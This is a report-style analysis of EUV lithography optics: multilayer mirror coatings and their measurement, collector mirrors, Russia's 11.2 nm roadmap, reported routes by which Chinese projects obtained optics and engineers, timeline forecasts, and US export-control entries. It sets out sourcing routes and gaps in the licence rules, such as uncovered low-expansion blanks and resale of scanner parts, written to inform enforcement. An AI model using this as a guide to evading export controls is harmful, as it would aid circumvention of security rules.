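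Germany's leading specialist outside ZEISS is optiX fab, a Jena company that grew out of the Fraunhofer institute IOF. Bühler's *optiX fab* gives the company's thickness accuracy as 1 to 3 picometres. Over 40 layer pairs this adds up to 0.04 to 0.12 nm, about what a production mirror needs. Bühler makes optiX fab's coating machines, so it is not a neutral source, but optiX fab's customers include builders of EUV equipment.

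ZEISS has published less about its coatings than about its polishing, but its finished optics have such low wavefront error that the six coatings can add very little.

The table gives the main published results for Mo/Si coatings. Two entries come from Fraunhofer IOF's *Development of a large area sputtering system for EUV optics* (2003) and a Chinese paper on a flat 120 mm sample, *磁控溅射方法制备直径120 mm高均匀性Mo/Si多层膜*. The Berkeley figure is from the Center for X-Ray Optics (CXRO) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and the Japanese figure is from Rigaku's *EUV optics*. A dash means there is no comparable value.

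| Maker | What it coated | Reflectivity | Thickness error | Where the reflectivity was checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| optiX fab (2023) | custom mirrors | over 70% | 1 to 3 pm per pair | PTB, Berlin |
| Fraunhofer IOF (2003) | areas of 150 and 300 mm | – | ±0.1% and ±0.2% | – |
| Lawrence Livermore (2002, 2007) | samples; two research mirrors | 70% | under 0.1 nm rms in total | Berkeley synchrotron |
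| CXRO | optics up to 300 mm | – | under 0.1% | – |
| Rigaku | commercial optics | typically 65% or more | – | – |
| Tongji (2023) | 200 mm curved | about 65% | ±0.3% | Hefei synchrotron |
| Tongji (2024) | 300 mm curved | 64 to 66%, on flat samples | ±0.45% | – |
| Changchun Institute (2015) | one optical element | – | under 0.1 nm rms in total | – |
| Chinese group, 120 mm sample | flat | 66.8% at 13.75 nm | 0.26% | a synchrotron |

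No public Chinese result combines the best reflectivity, a large curved mirror and 0.1 nm uniformity. But combining them seems to be a matter of engineering effort, since Chinese groups have published results at or near the required level for each except reflectivity, which is about five percentage points short.

### Stress in the coating

A perfectly even coating can still change a mirror's shape. Sputtered molybdenum and silicon push outwards along the surface with a stress of typically about 400 megapascals (MPa), which bends the glass. For a disc, the height of the bend is roughly

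bend = 3 × stress × t × (1 − ν) × r² / (E × h²)

where t is the thickness of the coating, r and h are the radius and thickness of the disc, and E and ν are the stiffness of the glass and its Poisson's ratio. A 280 nm coating on low-expansion glass 300 mm wide and 50 mm thick causes a bend of about 37 nm, some 400 times the allowance for a production mirror.

Most of this bend is a simple change of curvature. The optician can polish the opposite error into the glass beforehand, provided every coating run produces the same stress. Makers can also put a layer with the opposite stress underneath, or heat the coating gently, which relieves the stress but mixes the layers. They can also bombard part of each silicon layer with ions during deposition. Researchers in China have reduced the stress to about 100 MPa this way, losing about 1% of the reflectivity. At that stress, the bend would be 9 nm.

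### Checking a coating

A reflectometer selects a single wavelength from a synchrotron or a plasma source, aims a thin beam at the mirror and compares the light before and after reflection. The operator repeats this across the surface to find where the coating is too thick or too thin. The German metrology institute PTB does this at a synchrotron in Berlin, and optiX fab has its mirrors tested there before shipping them. PTB's American counterpart, NIST, can test mirrors up to 45 cm across.

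A Chinese program would have the Hefei synchrotron for measuring EUV reflectivity. It could also do most of its measurements without EUV light, because an ordinary laboratory X-ray diffractometer measures layer thickness very precisely. In Tongji's *Comparative Study*, the EUV reflectivity calculated from such X-ray measurements nearly matched the reflectivity measured at Hefei. Instead of measuring the large mirror itself, the group fixed small silicon wafers to a dummy of the same size and shape, coated the dummy and measured the wafers. The company optiX fab also uses dummies, and makes 10 to 100 trial runs before coating the real mirror.

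A laboratory can build a reflectometer for routine tests around a small plasma source, and Chinese companies sell these sources domestically. In a public contract, *大功率桌面级 EUV光源的合同*, Shanghai University agreed to pay a company in Shaanxi province 1.515 million yuan, or about 200,000 dollars, for a desktop EUV source to be delivered within 270 days.

### Collector mirrors

The collector is the largest and most steeply curved of the coated mirrors. The biggest that optiX fab has coated is 662 mm across and weighs 40 kg. Light strikes it at 6° near the centre and 36.5° at the edge, so each molybdenum-silicon layer pair must thicken by 23% towards the edge, from 6.883 to 8.459 nm, with an error below 10 pm. The recipe took a year to develop.

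Reflectivity is lower at such steep angles. Feigl, Perske and colleagues (2013) report in *LPP collector mirrors* that PTB measured a collector of this size at 3,360 points. Reflectivity averaged 53.5% for light polarised in the favourable direction, but only 44.7% for unpolarised light, which is what a plasma emits. A flat sample with 70% reflectivity is therefore weak evidence of how well its maker could coat a collector.

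Tongji's coated 300 mm substrate is the closest published Chinese equivalent. It was intended for an EUV source, but it is less than half as wide as a full collector, and its layers had to be only 5% thicker at the thickest point than at the thinnest. Its thickness error of ±0.45%, or about 30 pm, is twice what Feigl and colleagues allowed. The resulting wavelength mismatch would lose only a few per cent of the light, so it is still unproven whether Tongji can coat a full-size collector and vary the layer thickness as steeply as one requires.

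Collectors for sources that use infrared lasers may also carry a fine grating that diverts the laser light. According to a repost on Chanelink, Lin Nan's team at the Shanghai Institute has proposed a way to measure manufacturing errors in such gratings. That suggests the team is interested in making collectors, but it isn't evidence that the institute has made a full-sized one.

Tin from the plasma causes most of the damage to the collector mirror. The best collector in ASML's early NXE:3100 scanners lasted about 11 months, or 120 billion pulses. Running continuously at 50,000 pulses a second, it would have reached that number in 28 days. Better capping layers have since greatly extended collector life. A slow research scanner would wear its collector far more slowly than a production machine does.

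The damage affects only the top of the coating, so a worn collector is still valuable. Feigl and colleagues recovered 90% of the original reflectivity by renewing the top layers. When they stripped another collector completely and recoated it, its average reflectivity rose from 39.8% to 43.8%. A program that can coat collectors could therefore reuse its own indefinitely. It could also start with a discarded one from a chip plant, so the disposal of worn collectors deserves as much attention as the sale of new ones.

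Chinese companies still appear to find the collector difficult. 聯合新聞網's *陸產EUV光源樣機現身了 朗道燧岩展出高端曝光機心臟*, a Taiwanese report from the autumn of 2026, lists a long-lived collector among the main problems for laser-driven sources. Tom's Hardware points out that Langdao Silex, the startup behind the 15-watt prototype source, has not demonstrated a complete system for collecting the light. The 15 watts may therefore be the power at the plasma, and much less would reach a scanner.

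EUVIC Optics, a startup in Shenzhen, wants to avoid using a single large mirror. TecnoAndroid's *EuvLight raccoglie 50 milioni di yuan per la luce EUV cinese* describes a collector made of many small elements, modelled on an insect's eye, with a flow of hydrogen and a film of carbon nanotubes to keep tin away. Each element would need only a slight change in layer thickness and would fit into an ordinary coating chamber. The gaps between the elements would lose some light, and someone would have to align them all. EUVIC says its tabletop prototype suits chip inspection and tests of light-sensitive coatings, which is far short of a scanner. The idea is plausible, but the evidence so far comes from the company itself.

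### Russia's plan for 11.2 nm

Russia's Institute for Physics of Microstructures, in Nizhny Novgorod, published a roadmap in 2025 for scanners that would use 11.2 nm light instead of 13.5 nm, and mirrors coated with ruthenium and beryllium instead of molybdenum and silicon. Tom's Hardware summarises it in *Russia outlines EUV litho chipmaking tool roadmap through 2037*. The shorter wavelength gives about 20% better resolution at the same NA. The scanners would also use solid-state lasers, and would replace tin with xenon, a gas that does not build up on the collector as tin does.

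The physics is sound, and others have tried something similar. In the 1990s, Livermore made molybdenum-beryllium mirrors that reflected about 70% near 11.3 nm, and CXRO still offers that coating. The Russian group is also experienced, and in 2017 it reported reflectivity of more than 71% at the standard 13.5 nm after adding beryllium to molybdenum and silicon. That is higher than any figure in the table above.

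Whether 11.2 nm would produce more light overall depends on small differences in reflectivity, because some light is lost at every mirror. *On the Prospects of Lithography in the Region of Wavelengths Shorter than 13.5 nm* (Chkhalo, Durov and colleagues, 2023) compares 11.2 nm with 13.5 nm for a system with eleven mirrors.

The first planned machine is much simpler. *Russia outlines its 2037 chipmaking tool roadmap to sideline ASML* (2025), a post on the blog Fanatical Futurist, says it should arrive between 2026 and 2028, with two projection mirrors, 40 nm resolution, a field of up to 3 by 3 mm and an output of more than five wafers an hour. A standard 300 mm wafer would need nearly 8,000 exposures of that size, or about 11 a second at five wafers an hour. That seems too fast for a first machine, so the output figure may refer to smaller wafers.

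Russia's plan to use 11.2 nm light would spare it some watched purchases, mostly of things it could hardly buy anyway. It would have no use for ASML's mirrors or collectors, whose coatings do not reflect that wavelength. It would still need low-expansion blanks, polishing machines and interferometers. The shorter wavelength also makes the tolerances on shape 17% tighter and increases scattering from the same roughness by 45%. Tom's Hardware's *Russia plans EUV chipmaking tools that it says will be cheaper* says that existing EUV infrastructure would not work with the new wavelength, so Russia would have to develop its own, which could take a decade or more.

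Beryllium would add little as a tripwire, even though its dust is toxic and governments already restrict the metal for its nuclear uses. A 300 mm mirror would carry only about 0.03 grams of it, and the institute already has a supply. Foreign agencies would learn more from Russia's own publications, because the program is not a secret.

### What an observer could still watch

Coating skill is already too widespread to serve as a tripwire. China and Russia can coat research mirrors themselves, and other countries could hire a company to do it. *10 years of EUV multilayer design, fabrication, and characterization* (Feigl, Perske and colleagues, 2023) reports that optiX fab had delivered more than 23,000 EUV and X-ray mirrors by 2023. The company's customers include universities and synchrotrons as well as chipmakers. *Broad Band EUV/FUV Mirror Coatings for a Solar Spectrograph Mission* (Teriaca,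 Feigl and Schühle, 2018) shows that coatings of this kind are also used in solar telescopes. An order for a coated mirror is suspicious only if the mirror's size and curvature fit a scanner.

Reflectometers are also poor tripwires, because a program can measure its coatings with an X-ray diffractometer and time at a domestic synchrotron. Instruments that can hold a whole 40 kg collector are rare, but a program doesn't need one if it coats test wafers mounted on a dummy collector and measures those instead.

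Large deposition machines are the best candidates of the three. Each of optiX fab's four machines weighs 12 tonnes, and Bühler's predecessor developed the type with Fraunhofer, so the seller of such a machine knows what the customer intends to coat. Chambers for 300 mm optics are common in research. Störmer, Siewert and colleagues describe growing demand for large coated mirrors at X-ray light sources, but those mirrors are mostly long and nearly flat. A request to vary layer thickness across a steep, bowl-shaped mirror more than 600 mm wide strongly suggests an EUV collector.

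Even this tripwire would give only one signal, because a single machine could coat all the projection mirrors. If each of the six mirror designs needs 100 trial runs and a fleet of 18 scanners needs 108 finished mirrors, the total is 708 runs, or about two years at one run a day. The program might also build the machine itself, as Fraunhofer IOF has done for graded coatings, or modify one it already owns. If EUVIC's segmented collector works, a program would not need the large chamber at all.

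## Reported cases: how China's lithography projects obtained their optics

Since 2025, journalists and US officials have described several ways in which foreign optics or optical skill may have reached Chinese lithography projects: salvaged scanner parts, lenses resold inside China, a suspected shipment of EUV equipment, and engineers hired away from ASML. Nearly all of this information came from people's accounts. No published invoice or customs entry revealed any of the projects, although US officials say they have shipping evidence in one case.

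### The Shenzhen prototype

Most of what the public knows about China's EUV prototype comes from a single Reuters article, Potkin's *How China built its ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival the West*, published in December 2025. Potkin reported that a team in a high-security Shenzhen laboratory had completed the machine in early 2025. The machine fills nearly an entire factory floor because the team failed to match the size of ASML's scanners and enlarged its own to get more power. At the time of the report, it had generated EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip.

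Her main sources were two anonymous people with knowledge of the project. They said the project salvages components from older ASML machines and buys parts from ASML's suppliers on second-hand markets, sometimes through intermediary companies that hide the final buyer. One of them and another source said the prototype also contains export-restricted components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. Nikon declined to comment, and Canon said it was not aware of such reports. Huawei, which reportedly coordinates the companies and institutes involved, did not respond, and neither did the Chinese authorities.

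The article does not identify the Japanese components. Nikon once built an experimental EUV scanner, but both companies also make deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and the parts could be stages or sensors from those. The phrase "older ASML machines" is also ambiguous. ASML told Reuters that it has never sold an EUV system to a customer in China, so the used ASML machines on the Chinese market should be DUV models, which contain no EUV mirrors. Yet Potkin also describes a team of around 100 recent graduates who take apart and reassemble components from both EUV and DUV machines. If that is right, some EUV parts have reached China by a route that nobody has publicly explained.

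The two people said the prototype lags behind ASML's machines mainly because the team struggled to get optics comparable to those of ZEISS, which declined to comment. According to one of them, the Changchun Institute integrated EUV light into the prototype's optical system. That made the machine operational, but the optics still needed significant refinement. It is unclear from this account whether Changchun, whose published mirrors fall well short of production accuracy, made the prototype's mirrors itself or adapted salvaged ones. The account suggests that the project had no complete set of ZEISS projection optics in good condition, since a team with such a set would be unlikely to describe optics as its main problem.

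TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, and heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* repeat the Reuters report without adding independent confirmation. Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* argues that nobody could build an EUV scanner from spare or scrap parts, or reverse-engineer one from its components. This claim is too strong if it includes machines that only emit EUV light, but the Shenzhen prototype has not so far disproved it for machines that print chips.

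In October 2026, Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, told international media that China is developing its own EUV equipment. He gave no date, according to the Russian technology site iXBT. His statement confirms that China is trying to build EUV machines, which few people doubted, but it doesn't confirm the details of the Shenzhen project or where its parts came from.

The sale of an old DUV scanner would reveal little about an EUV project, because a small chipmaker or a spare-parts dealer might also bid for one. Potkin's sources said that international banks regularly auction older chipmaking equipment, and she found listings on Alibaba's auction site for older ASML lithography machines sold in China as recently as October 2025. The listings show that a second-hand market exists, but they do not connect any sale to the prototype in Shenzhen.

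### ZEISS lenses in a deep-ultraviolet machine

A more specific report of foreign optics in a Chinese machine concerns DUV rather than EUV lithography. In September 2026, Eleanor Olcott and Zijing Wu of the *Financial Times* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the Shanghai equipment maker Yuliangsheng uses ZEISS projection lenses. ZEISS said it sells its lithography optics only to ASML. TNW's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports* summarises the article without independently verifying it.

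The report is an example of how a component can reach a buyer whom its maker refuses to supply. It is not evidence that anyone in China has obtained EUV optics. Glass absorbs EUV light, so the lenses in the report cannot replace EUV mirrors.

Industry insiders told the *Financial Times* that such lenses are available on the secondary market in China. ZEISS could have sold a lens to ASML, which shipped it to China inside a scanner, and the scanner's owner could later have resold the machine or its parts. In that case, ZEISS's statement would be true even though the lens ended up in a competing product. This is only a possible explanation, because nobody has published the age, serial number or seller of any of the lenses. Neither the *Financial Times* nor TNW alleges that the purchase was illegal.

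If the explanation is correct, customs data would have been of little use. The lens would have entered China years earlier in an ordinary scanner for an ordinary chipmaker, and the revealing purchase would have happened entirely inside the country. Only the previous owner, the dealer, or a service engineer who noticed a missing scanner could have reported it.

The second-hand market could probably supply a small production run. The *Financial Times* reported that Yuliangsheng expects to produce 12 machines in 2026. Two months earlier, the technology publication *The Information* had reported that an unnamed state-backed company planned to make about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. Potkin identified that company as Shanghai Aishengna in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*. Her source said Aishengna had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng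 and from SMEE, an established Chinese lithography company. The two production plans may therefore overlap.

Each machine needs one projection lens, so these plans would require five to 12 lenses in 2026. That seems attainable, because China has bought so many ASML machines. Twenty lenses a year would be harder, because chipmakers tend to keep working scanners as long as they can, and removing a scanner's lens normally takes it out of service.

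According to TNW, Huawei's venture arm and a second Huawei-backed fund have invested in Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, a maker of very precise optics that split off from the crystal manufacturer Castech in 2022. The second fund bought 37% of Zhiqi for about $15 million in 2023, valuing the company at around $40 million. For comparison, ASML paid €1 billion in 2017 for a minority stake in ZEISS's semiconductor division. The investment shows that Huawei wants an alternative to ZEISS, but a company as small as Zhiqi may be a long way from replacing a ZEISS lens.

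In this case, company records revealed more than trade records did. Aishengna has no website and discloses nothing about its operations, but corporate and recruitment records show that it shares an address with Yuliangsheng. Yuliangsheng is an affiliate of the equipment maker SiCarrier. According to the *Financial Times*, SiCarrier has close ties to Huawei, but Huawei denies any affiliation. A supplier who checked only the name on an order could easily miss who was behind it.

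### The suspected EUV scanner of June 2026

Bloomberg revealed in June 2026 that the US suspected an ASML machine had reached China. According to Jacobs, in *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick raised the matter directly with ASML's leadership, including at a meeting in April. Several senior officials then told Bloomberg anonymously that they doubted ASML's good faith.

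The officials claimed that ASML had shipped Chinese customers specialised transport equipment and other components for use with EUV systems, but they did not say they had proof of an EUV scanner operating in China. They said they had evidence of the shipments but declined to release it because it was sensitive. If such records exist, this is the only case in which shipment records, and not just testimony, raised the alarm. Outsiders cannot judge whether the goods were specific to EUV.

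ASML denied both claims. The company said in a statement, quoted by Shah, Dey and Peverieri in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*, that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, nor "any component, module or equipment specially designed to be used in an EUV machine". It also circulated a document in Washington that gives totals of 314 EUV machines in use and 26 decommissioned, none of them in China. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?* reports that ASML claims to know the exact location of all 340, and that its own engineers handle the components it ships to customers' plants.

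Smuggling a whole scanner would be very hard. According to Tom's Hardware, an EUV machine weighs 180 tons, has about 100,000 components and needs several aircraft to move it. Many industry experts told The Economist that such a shipment was highly unlikely. Some thought that related components could have reached China through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. Others suspected that the real issue was ASML's trade in older DUV machines and parts, most of which export controls do not cover. People briefed on the allegation called it "unverified" yet "not unfounded". The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said in early July that his government was not investigating it.

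Both ASML and the US officials have something to gain. ASML expects China to provide about a fifth of its revenue in 2026, and a bill in the US Congress would effectively ban its sales of the more advanced DUV machines there. Evidence of a leak would strengthen the case for that bill. The US officials want tighter controls and were already frustrated that ASML had hurried to ship DUV machines before earlier rules took effect.

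ASML's denial is also limited to goods that ASML itself shipped and that were designed specially for EUV machines. It does not cover parts that fit both EUV and DUV scanners, or anything sold by a supplier or a scrap dealer. The two sides could therefore be describing the same shipments and disagreeing about how to classify them.

Another possibility is that US intelligence had picked up signs of the Shenzhen prototype. An analyst with fragmentary information might mistake a machine containing some EUV components from ASML's supply chain for a smuggled scanner, and ASML's count of its own machines would still be correct. This is conjecture, since no official has publicly made the connection.

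### Second-hand mirrors

ASML's document counts whole machines, but a secret program might settle for the mirrors. The 26 decommissioned scanners therefore deserve more attention than the 314 in use. A retired scanner no longer needs the network connection through which a working one sends data to ASML. Chipmakers have strong reasons to protect the scanners they use, but the owner of a retired one may see it mainly as something to dispose of.

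If each of the 26 had six projection mirrors, there were 156 in all, more than the 108 that a secret fleet of 18 scanners would need. The usable supply must be smaller, because some of the oldest machines printed coarser patterns and ASML may have reused or destroyed parts from others. None of these mirrors has been publicly reported missing. ASML presumably tracks its most valuable optics individually, but knowing where a retired scanner is does not prove that its mirrors are still inside.

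A buyer who combined loose mirrors from different scanners would have to remeasure and realign them as a set. An intact projection system would be far more useful, but it would also be much bigger, and its absence from an inventory would be easier to notice. According to heise online, even a complete scanner would be of little use without ASML's support, because ASML's engineers help install and maintain it.

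A program's engineers could still study a single salvaged mirror to learn its approximate shape, the design of its coating and how ZEISS mounted it. That would spare them some dead ends, but they would not learn how to polish another mirror to within 0.09 nm. Potkin's sources describe roughly this situation, in which a team has learned a good deal by dismantling scanners but still cannot make its own optics.

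China can obtain DUV lenses through resale much more easily than EUV mirrors because it already has many DUV scanners. Keeping EUV mirrors hard to obtain this way means treating the scrapping of an EUV scanner as seriously as the sale of a new one. An inspector could match the mirrors' serial numbers against ZEISS's delivery records and watch the mirrors being destroyed. This would be manageable because only 26 EUV scanners have been retired so far.

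### Recruited engineers

Experienced staff may have contributed more to the Shenzhen prototype than salvaged parts did. Potkin's sources said reverse-engineering ASML's machines would have been nearly impossible without former ASML engineers. The team includes recently retired, Chinese-born engineers and scientists from ASML, who know sensitive details but face fewer professional constraints than current employees.

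One veteran engineer received a generous signing bonus and an identity card with a false name. Inside the compound he recognised former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases, according to a person familiar with his recruitment. A second person independently confirmed the false identities. Two current ASML employees of Chinese nationality in the Netherlands told Reuters that Huawei recruiters had approached them since at least 2020. A government recruitment drive that began in 2019 offered semiconductor experts working abroad signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help buying a home, according to policy documents.

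The best-known recruit is Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light source technology. His team at the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Neither Lin nor the institute commented. Lin specialises in light sources, however, and ASML buys its mirrors from ZEISS. ASML's engineers know how the optics fit into a scanner and how to maintain them, but most of the people who know how to polish and measure the mirrors work at ZEISS.

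Reuters does not name any former ZEISS employee on the project. This is consistent with a machine that can make EUV light but lacks good optics, though the optics might well have lagged anyway. An experienced ZEISS metrologist could explain why two measurements of the same mirror disagree, which might save a program years. Recruiting one would therefore matter more for the mirrors than recruiting another light-source expert.

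Employers have limited ways to stop these moves. ASML says it cannot control where former employees work, although confidentiality clauses still bind them, and European privacy law limits how far it can track them. It lets only selected employees see its EUV information. In 2019 it won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer it accused of stealing trade secrets, but he filed for bankruptcy and, according to court documents, continues to operate in Beijing with government support. Reuters could not determine whether anyone has taken legal action against the former employees in the EUV project.

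Dutch intelligence warned in April 2025 that China was recruiting Western scientists and employees of high-tech companies, and the Netherlands is preparing rules that would require research institutions to screen personnel. Buckley and Barnes report in *China's spies set sights on AI semiconductors years before Nvidia scandal* that China's Ministry of State Security has set up a team to help overcome foreign export controls. Its reported work includes helping companies smuggle advanced chips and collecting intelligence on the semiconductor supply chain. The same skills could be used to obtain mirrors, though this is not evidence of a campaign to do so.

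Recruitment left clearer public evidence than the purchase of parts did. Reuters could read policy documents, patent filings and a March 2025 job advertisement in which the Changchun Institute offered lithography researchers with doctorates "uncapped" salaries, research grants of up to 4 million yuan and a further 1 million yuan in personal subsidies. Someone following these sources would have known that China was investing heavily in lithography, but not that a prototype existed. The sources could also disappear, because a program that already gives its engineers false names can stop advertising jobs and filing patents.

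### When China might have EUV

Forecasts of China's success range from 2028 to about 2041, but they describe different achievements. UBS and ZEISS gave their forecasts as a number of years, so the table shows them as dates counted from September 2026. Both forecasts appear in Kyriasoglou and Engle's *China 15 years behind in developing top chipmaking tools*.

| Source of the forecast | Date | What China would have by then | The source's interest |
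|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government target, reported by Reuters | 2028 | working chips from the Shenzhen prototype | wants to push the project forward |
| People close to the project, reported by Reuters | 2030 | working chips from the Shenzhen prototype | unknown, since they are anonymous |
| UBS analysts | 2036 or later | domestic EUV technology | advise investors |
| Frank Rohmund, head of ZEISS's semiconductor division | about 2041 | its own EUV lithography machines | his division is the sole supplier of ASML's EUV optics |

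The government's date is a target, and people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. To meet either date, the prototype would only have to produce working chips, even if it processed just a few wafers a day, with many defects and at a cost no commercial customer would pay.

Rohmund and the UBS analysts define their milestones less precisely. Both compare China with an industry in which ASML sells reliable machines to chipmakers, so they probably mean something close to a commercial scanner. Rohmund called 15 years a "reasonable assumption" and conceded that China's progress is hard to quantify.

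Rohmund has conflicting interests in this estimate. A long one reassures customers and investors that ZEISS and ASML remain far ahead, but he also opposes wider export controls because he says they accelerate innovation in China, and a shorter estimate would have strengthened that argument. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, who has a similar commercial interest, said in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years".

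Judging by ASML's history, all four dates could be roughly right. ASML had its first working prototype in 2001, research partners began installing its machines in 2006, and Samsung and TSMC introduced commercial EUV processes in 2018 and 2019. If China followed the same schedule from its early-2025 prototype, it would have research machines around 2030 and commercial production around 2042. The UBS analysts' view that Chinese lithography is about where ASML was in 2004 implies a similar date for commercial production, since ASML needed about 15 more years from there to reach commercial EUV.

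China could move faster than ASML did because it knows that EUV works and employs people who helped to build it. But ASML could rely on ZEISS for its mirrors, while China has to develop the scanner and its optics at the same time. Progress on the mirrors is therefore a better guide to when China will have a working machine than progress on the light source, which gets most of the publicity.

The announcements of late 2026 mostly concern light sources. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts Langdao Silex's source three to five years from mass production, or between 2029 and 2031. The "90%" is the company's claim about how much of the source is domestic and does not cover a scanner's mirrors. In November, the founder of EUVIC Optics said that his company had built China's first engineering prototype of a laser-driven EUV source, according to iXBT. His claim to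 be first is hard to reconcile with the Reuters account of a machine that was already producing EUV light in early 2025, unless the Shenzhen team uses another kind of source or he was counting only public projects. Both companies are startups with products to promote, and EUVIC had just raised about $7 million.

Huawei does not seem to be relying on EUV alone. Yu also described a strategy to shorten the connections inside chips and pack their logic more tightly. The company hopes to reach a transistor density comparable to that of a conventional 1.4-nanometre process by 2031, a generation beyond today's most advanced chips. If the strategy succeeds even partly, Huawei will be under less pressure to rush an EUV scanner into production.

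For anyone enforcing a limit on chip production, the most important date is when a few slow scanners can expose enough wafers to matter, even if no chipmaker outside China would buy the scanners. That date falls between these forecasts, possibly in the early 2030s, when Rohmund's forecast of about 2041 for a competitive machine could still look reasonable.

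## Which optics purchases need an export licence

A company that needs a licence to export a mirror has to tell its government who the buyer is, what the item is and what the buyer says it is for. Officials can then ask for the drawing, or notice that another company has applied to send something similar to the same address. Without a licence requirement, they see at most a customs declaration, which has far less detail. A secret program is unlikely to apply openly, but under a licence requirement it has to lie, find a middleman or do without the mirror, and a false application is itself evidence.

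### How the US list works

The US rules for dual-use items, which have both civilian uses and uses that governments restrict, centre on *The Commerce Control List* of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Each entry in the August 2026 edition has a code such as 3B001. The first digit gives the field (2 for materials processing, 3 for electronics, 6 for sensors, lasers and optics) and the letter gives the type of item (A for equipment and components, B for production and test equipment, C for materials, E for technology). Goods under US jurisdiction that match no entry are called EAR99 and usually need no licence unless the destination, the buyer or the intended use requires one.

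Many entries come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agree on a common list of arms and dual-use items. The table gives the entries that matter for EUV optics. For 2B002 and 6B004, it gives the limits from recent Wassenaar lists, which the US normally copies.

| Item | US entry | What the entry covers | Destinations that need a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanner and its specially designed components | 3B001.f.1 | any light source below 193 nm | Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia |
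| EUV mask blank | 3B001.j | molybdenum-silicon reflector, designed for EUV, meets industry standard SEMI P37 | most countries outside a group of close allies |
| Finished EUV mask | 3B001.q | chip pattern on such a blank | all countries, with exceptions for some partners |
| Coating machine for EUV masks | 3B001.k | ion-beam or other physical vapour deposition of the reflector | same as for scanners |
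| Large aspheric optic | 6A004.e | wider than 400 mm, roughness below 1 nm rms, CTE below 3,000 ppb/K | most countries outside a group of close allies |
| Interferometer for curved surfaces | 6B004.b | aperture over 10 cm, accuracy of 2 nm or better | most countries outside a group of close allies |
| Optical finishing machine | 2B002 | shape to better than 1 micrometre, roughness better than 100 nm, four or more coordinated axes, certain processes | most countries outside a group of close allies |
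| Other equipment for making or testing optical elements | 3B991.a, 3B992.a | no performance limit | a handful of heavily sanctioned countries |
| Uncoated low-expansion blank | apparently none | – | none under the list itself |

The last column omits country-specific sanctions, which for Russia go much further than the list. It also omits licence exceptions, which let exporters ship mask blanks, but not lithography equipment, to many countries without an individual licence. An exception for large aspheres applies only to shipments worth up to $3,000.

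### Scanners and the mirrors made for them

The scanner entry covers machines that expose wafers by stepping or scanning, using light with a wavelength below 193 nm. It applies whatever their resolution, so it includes a crude EUV prototype as well as an ASML production machine. It would also cover Shintake's proposed stepper and Russia's planned 11.2 nm scanners.

DUV machines have to pass two further tests before the same entry applies. The first is a calculated resolution of 45 nm or less, using the Rayleigh formula with k₁ fixed at 0.25. The best immersion scanners, with an NA of 1.35, easily meet it:

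0.25 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 36 nm

The second test is whether one machine can align successive patterns to within 1.50 nm. Scanners with an alignment error above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm fall under a separate entry, 3B993.

3B001 covers projection mirrors because its heading includes "specially designed" components. A note in the general optics entry, 6A004, also refers readers to 3B001 for mirrors and aspheric elements made for lithography equipment. According to a US rule in the Federal Register (2024), controls on chipmaking equipment and its parts are central to countering China's plans for advanced chip production.

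Broadly, US regulations treat a component as specially designed if it was developed for use in a listed machine, unless an equivalent part already does the same job in unlisted equipment. A seller can usually classify a projection mirror from its drawing, provided it has someone who can recognise what the drawing shows. A simple curved mirror with no obvious place in a scanner is harder to classify, and its classification depends more on what the seller knows about the project.

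The geographical limits are less logical. As written, the rules would let an American company send a scanner mirror without a licence to some countries for which it would need one to send a large telescope mirror. This seems to be because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) expanded the chipmaking entries as part of a policy aimed at China, whereas the optics entry reflects older and broader security concerns. The mismatch has limited practical effect while the leading maker of scanner mirrors is in Germany, but it would matter if a secret program were based outside the embargoed countries.

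### Large mirrors

Some mirrors need a licence whatever their purpose. Entry 6A004.e covers aspheric elements more than 400 mm across that also meet its limits on roughness and thermal expansion. The expansion limit is 3,000 ppb/K, 600 times the 5 ppb/K typical of EUV-grade glass. Fused silica and silicon, the two main substitutes for a slow scanner, are both below that limit, so a program could not avoid this entry by switching to either.

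The roughness limit of 1 nm is also much looser than the roughly 0.1 nm that EUV requires. Under a technical note, manufacturers don't have to measure the roughness unless they intended the mirror to meet or exceed the limit. The entry sets no limit on figure error, the property in which EUV mirrors differ most from other optics.

It also exempts mirrors less than a metre wide whose focal length is at least 4.5 times their width. Shintake's larger mirror, at 540 mm, would need a focal length of at least 2.43 metres to qualify, which seems unlikely in a system with only two metres between mask and wafer. A standard collector exceeds the size limit, but one with an aluminium body would fail the expansion test because aluminium expands by about 23,000 ppb/K. Such a collector would still count as a scanner component under 3B001.

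Many projection mirrors are narrower than 400 mm. The only entry relevant to them covers components specially designed for lithography equipment, so the seller has to recognise what the mirrors are for.

### Blanks

No entry clearly covers an uncoated blank of low-expansion glass. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists raw optical substrates in 6A004.c only if they are qualified for use in space. The mask-blank entry, 3B001.j, requires a molybdenum-silicon reflector, so it does not apply to bare glass. Entry 3B991 lists substrates specially designed for X-ray masks, which might include bare EUV mask substrates, but it requires a licence for very few destinations.

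The two entries for optical materials do not seem to cover low-expansion glass either. Entry 6C994 covers fluoride compounds and the preforms from which manufacturers draw fluoride optical fibre. Entry 6C004 has in recent Wassenaar editions included glass with less than 5 parts per million of hydroxyl groups and less than 1 part per million of metals. Titania-doped silica and Zerodur contain far more metal than that, so 6C004 would not cover them unless the metal limit applied only to impurities.

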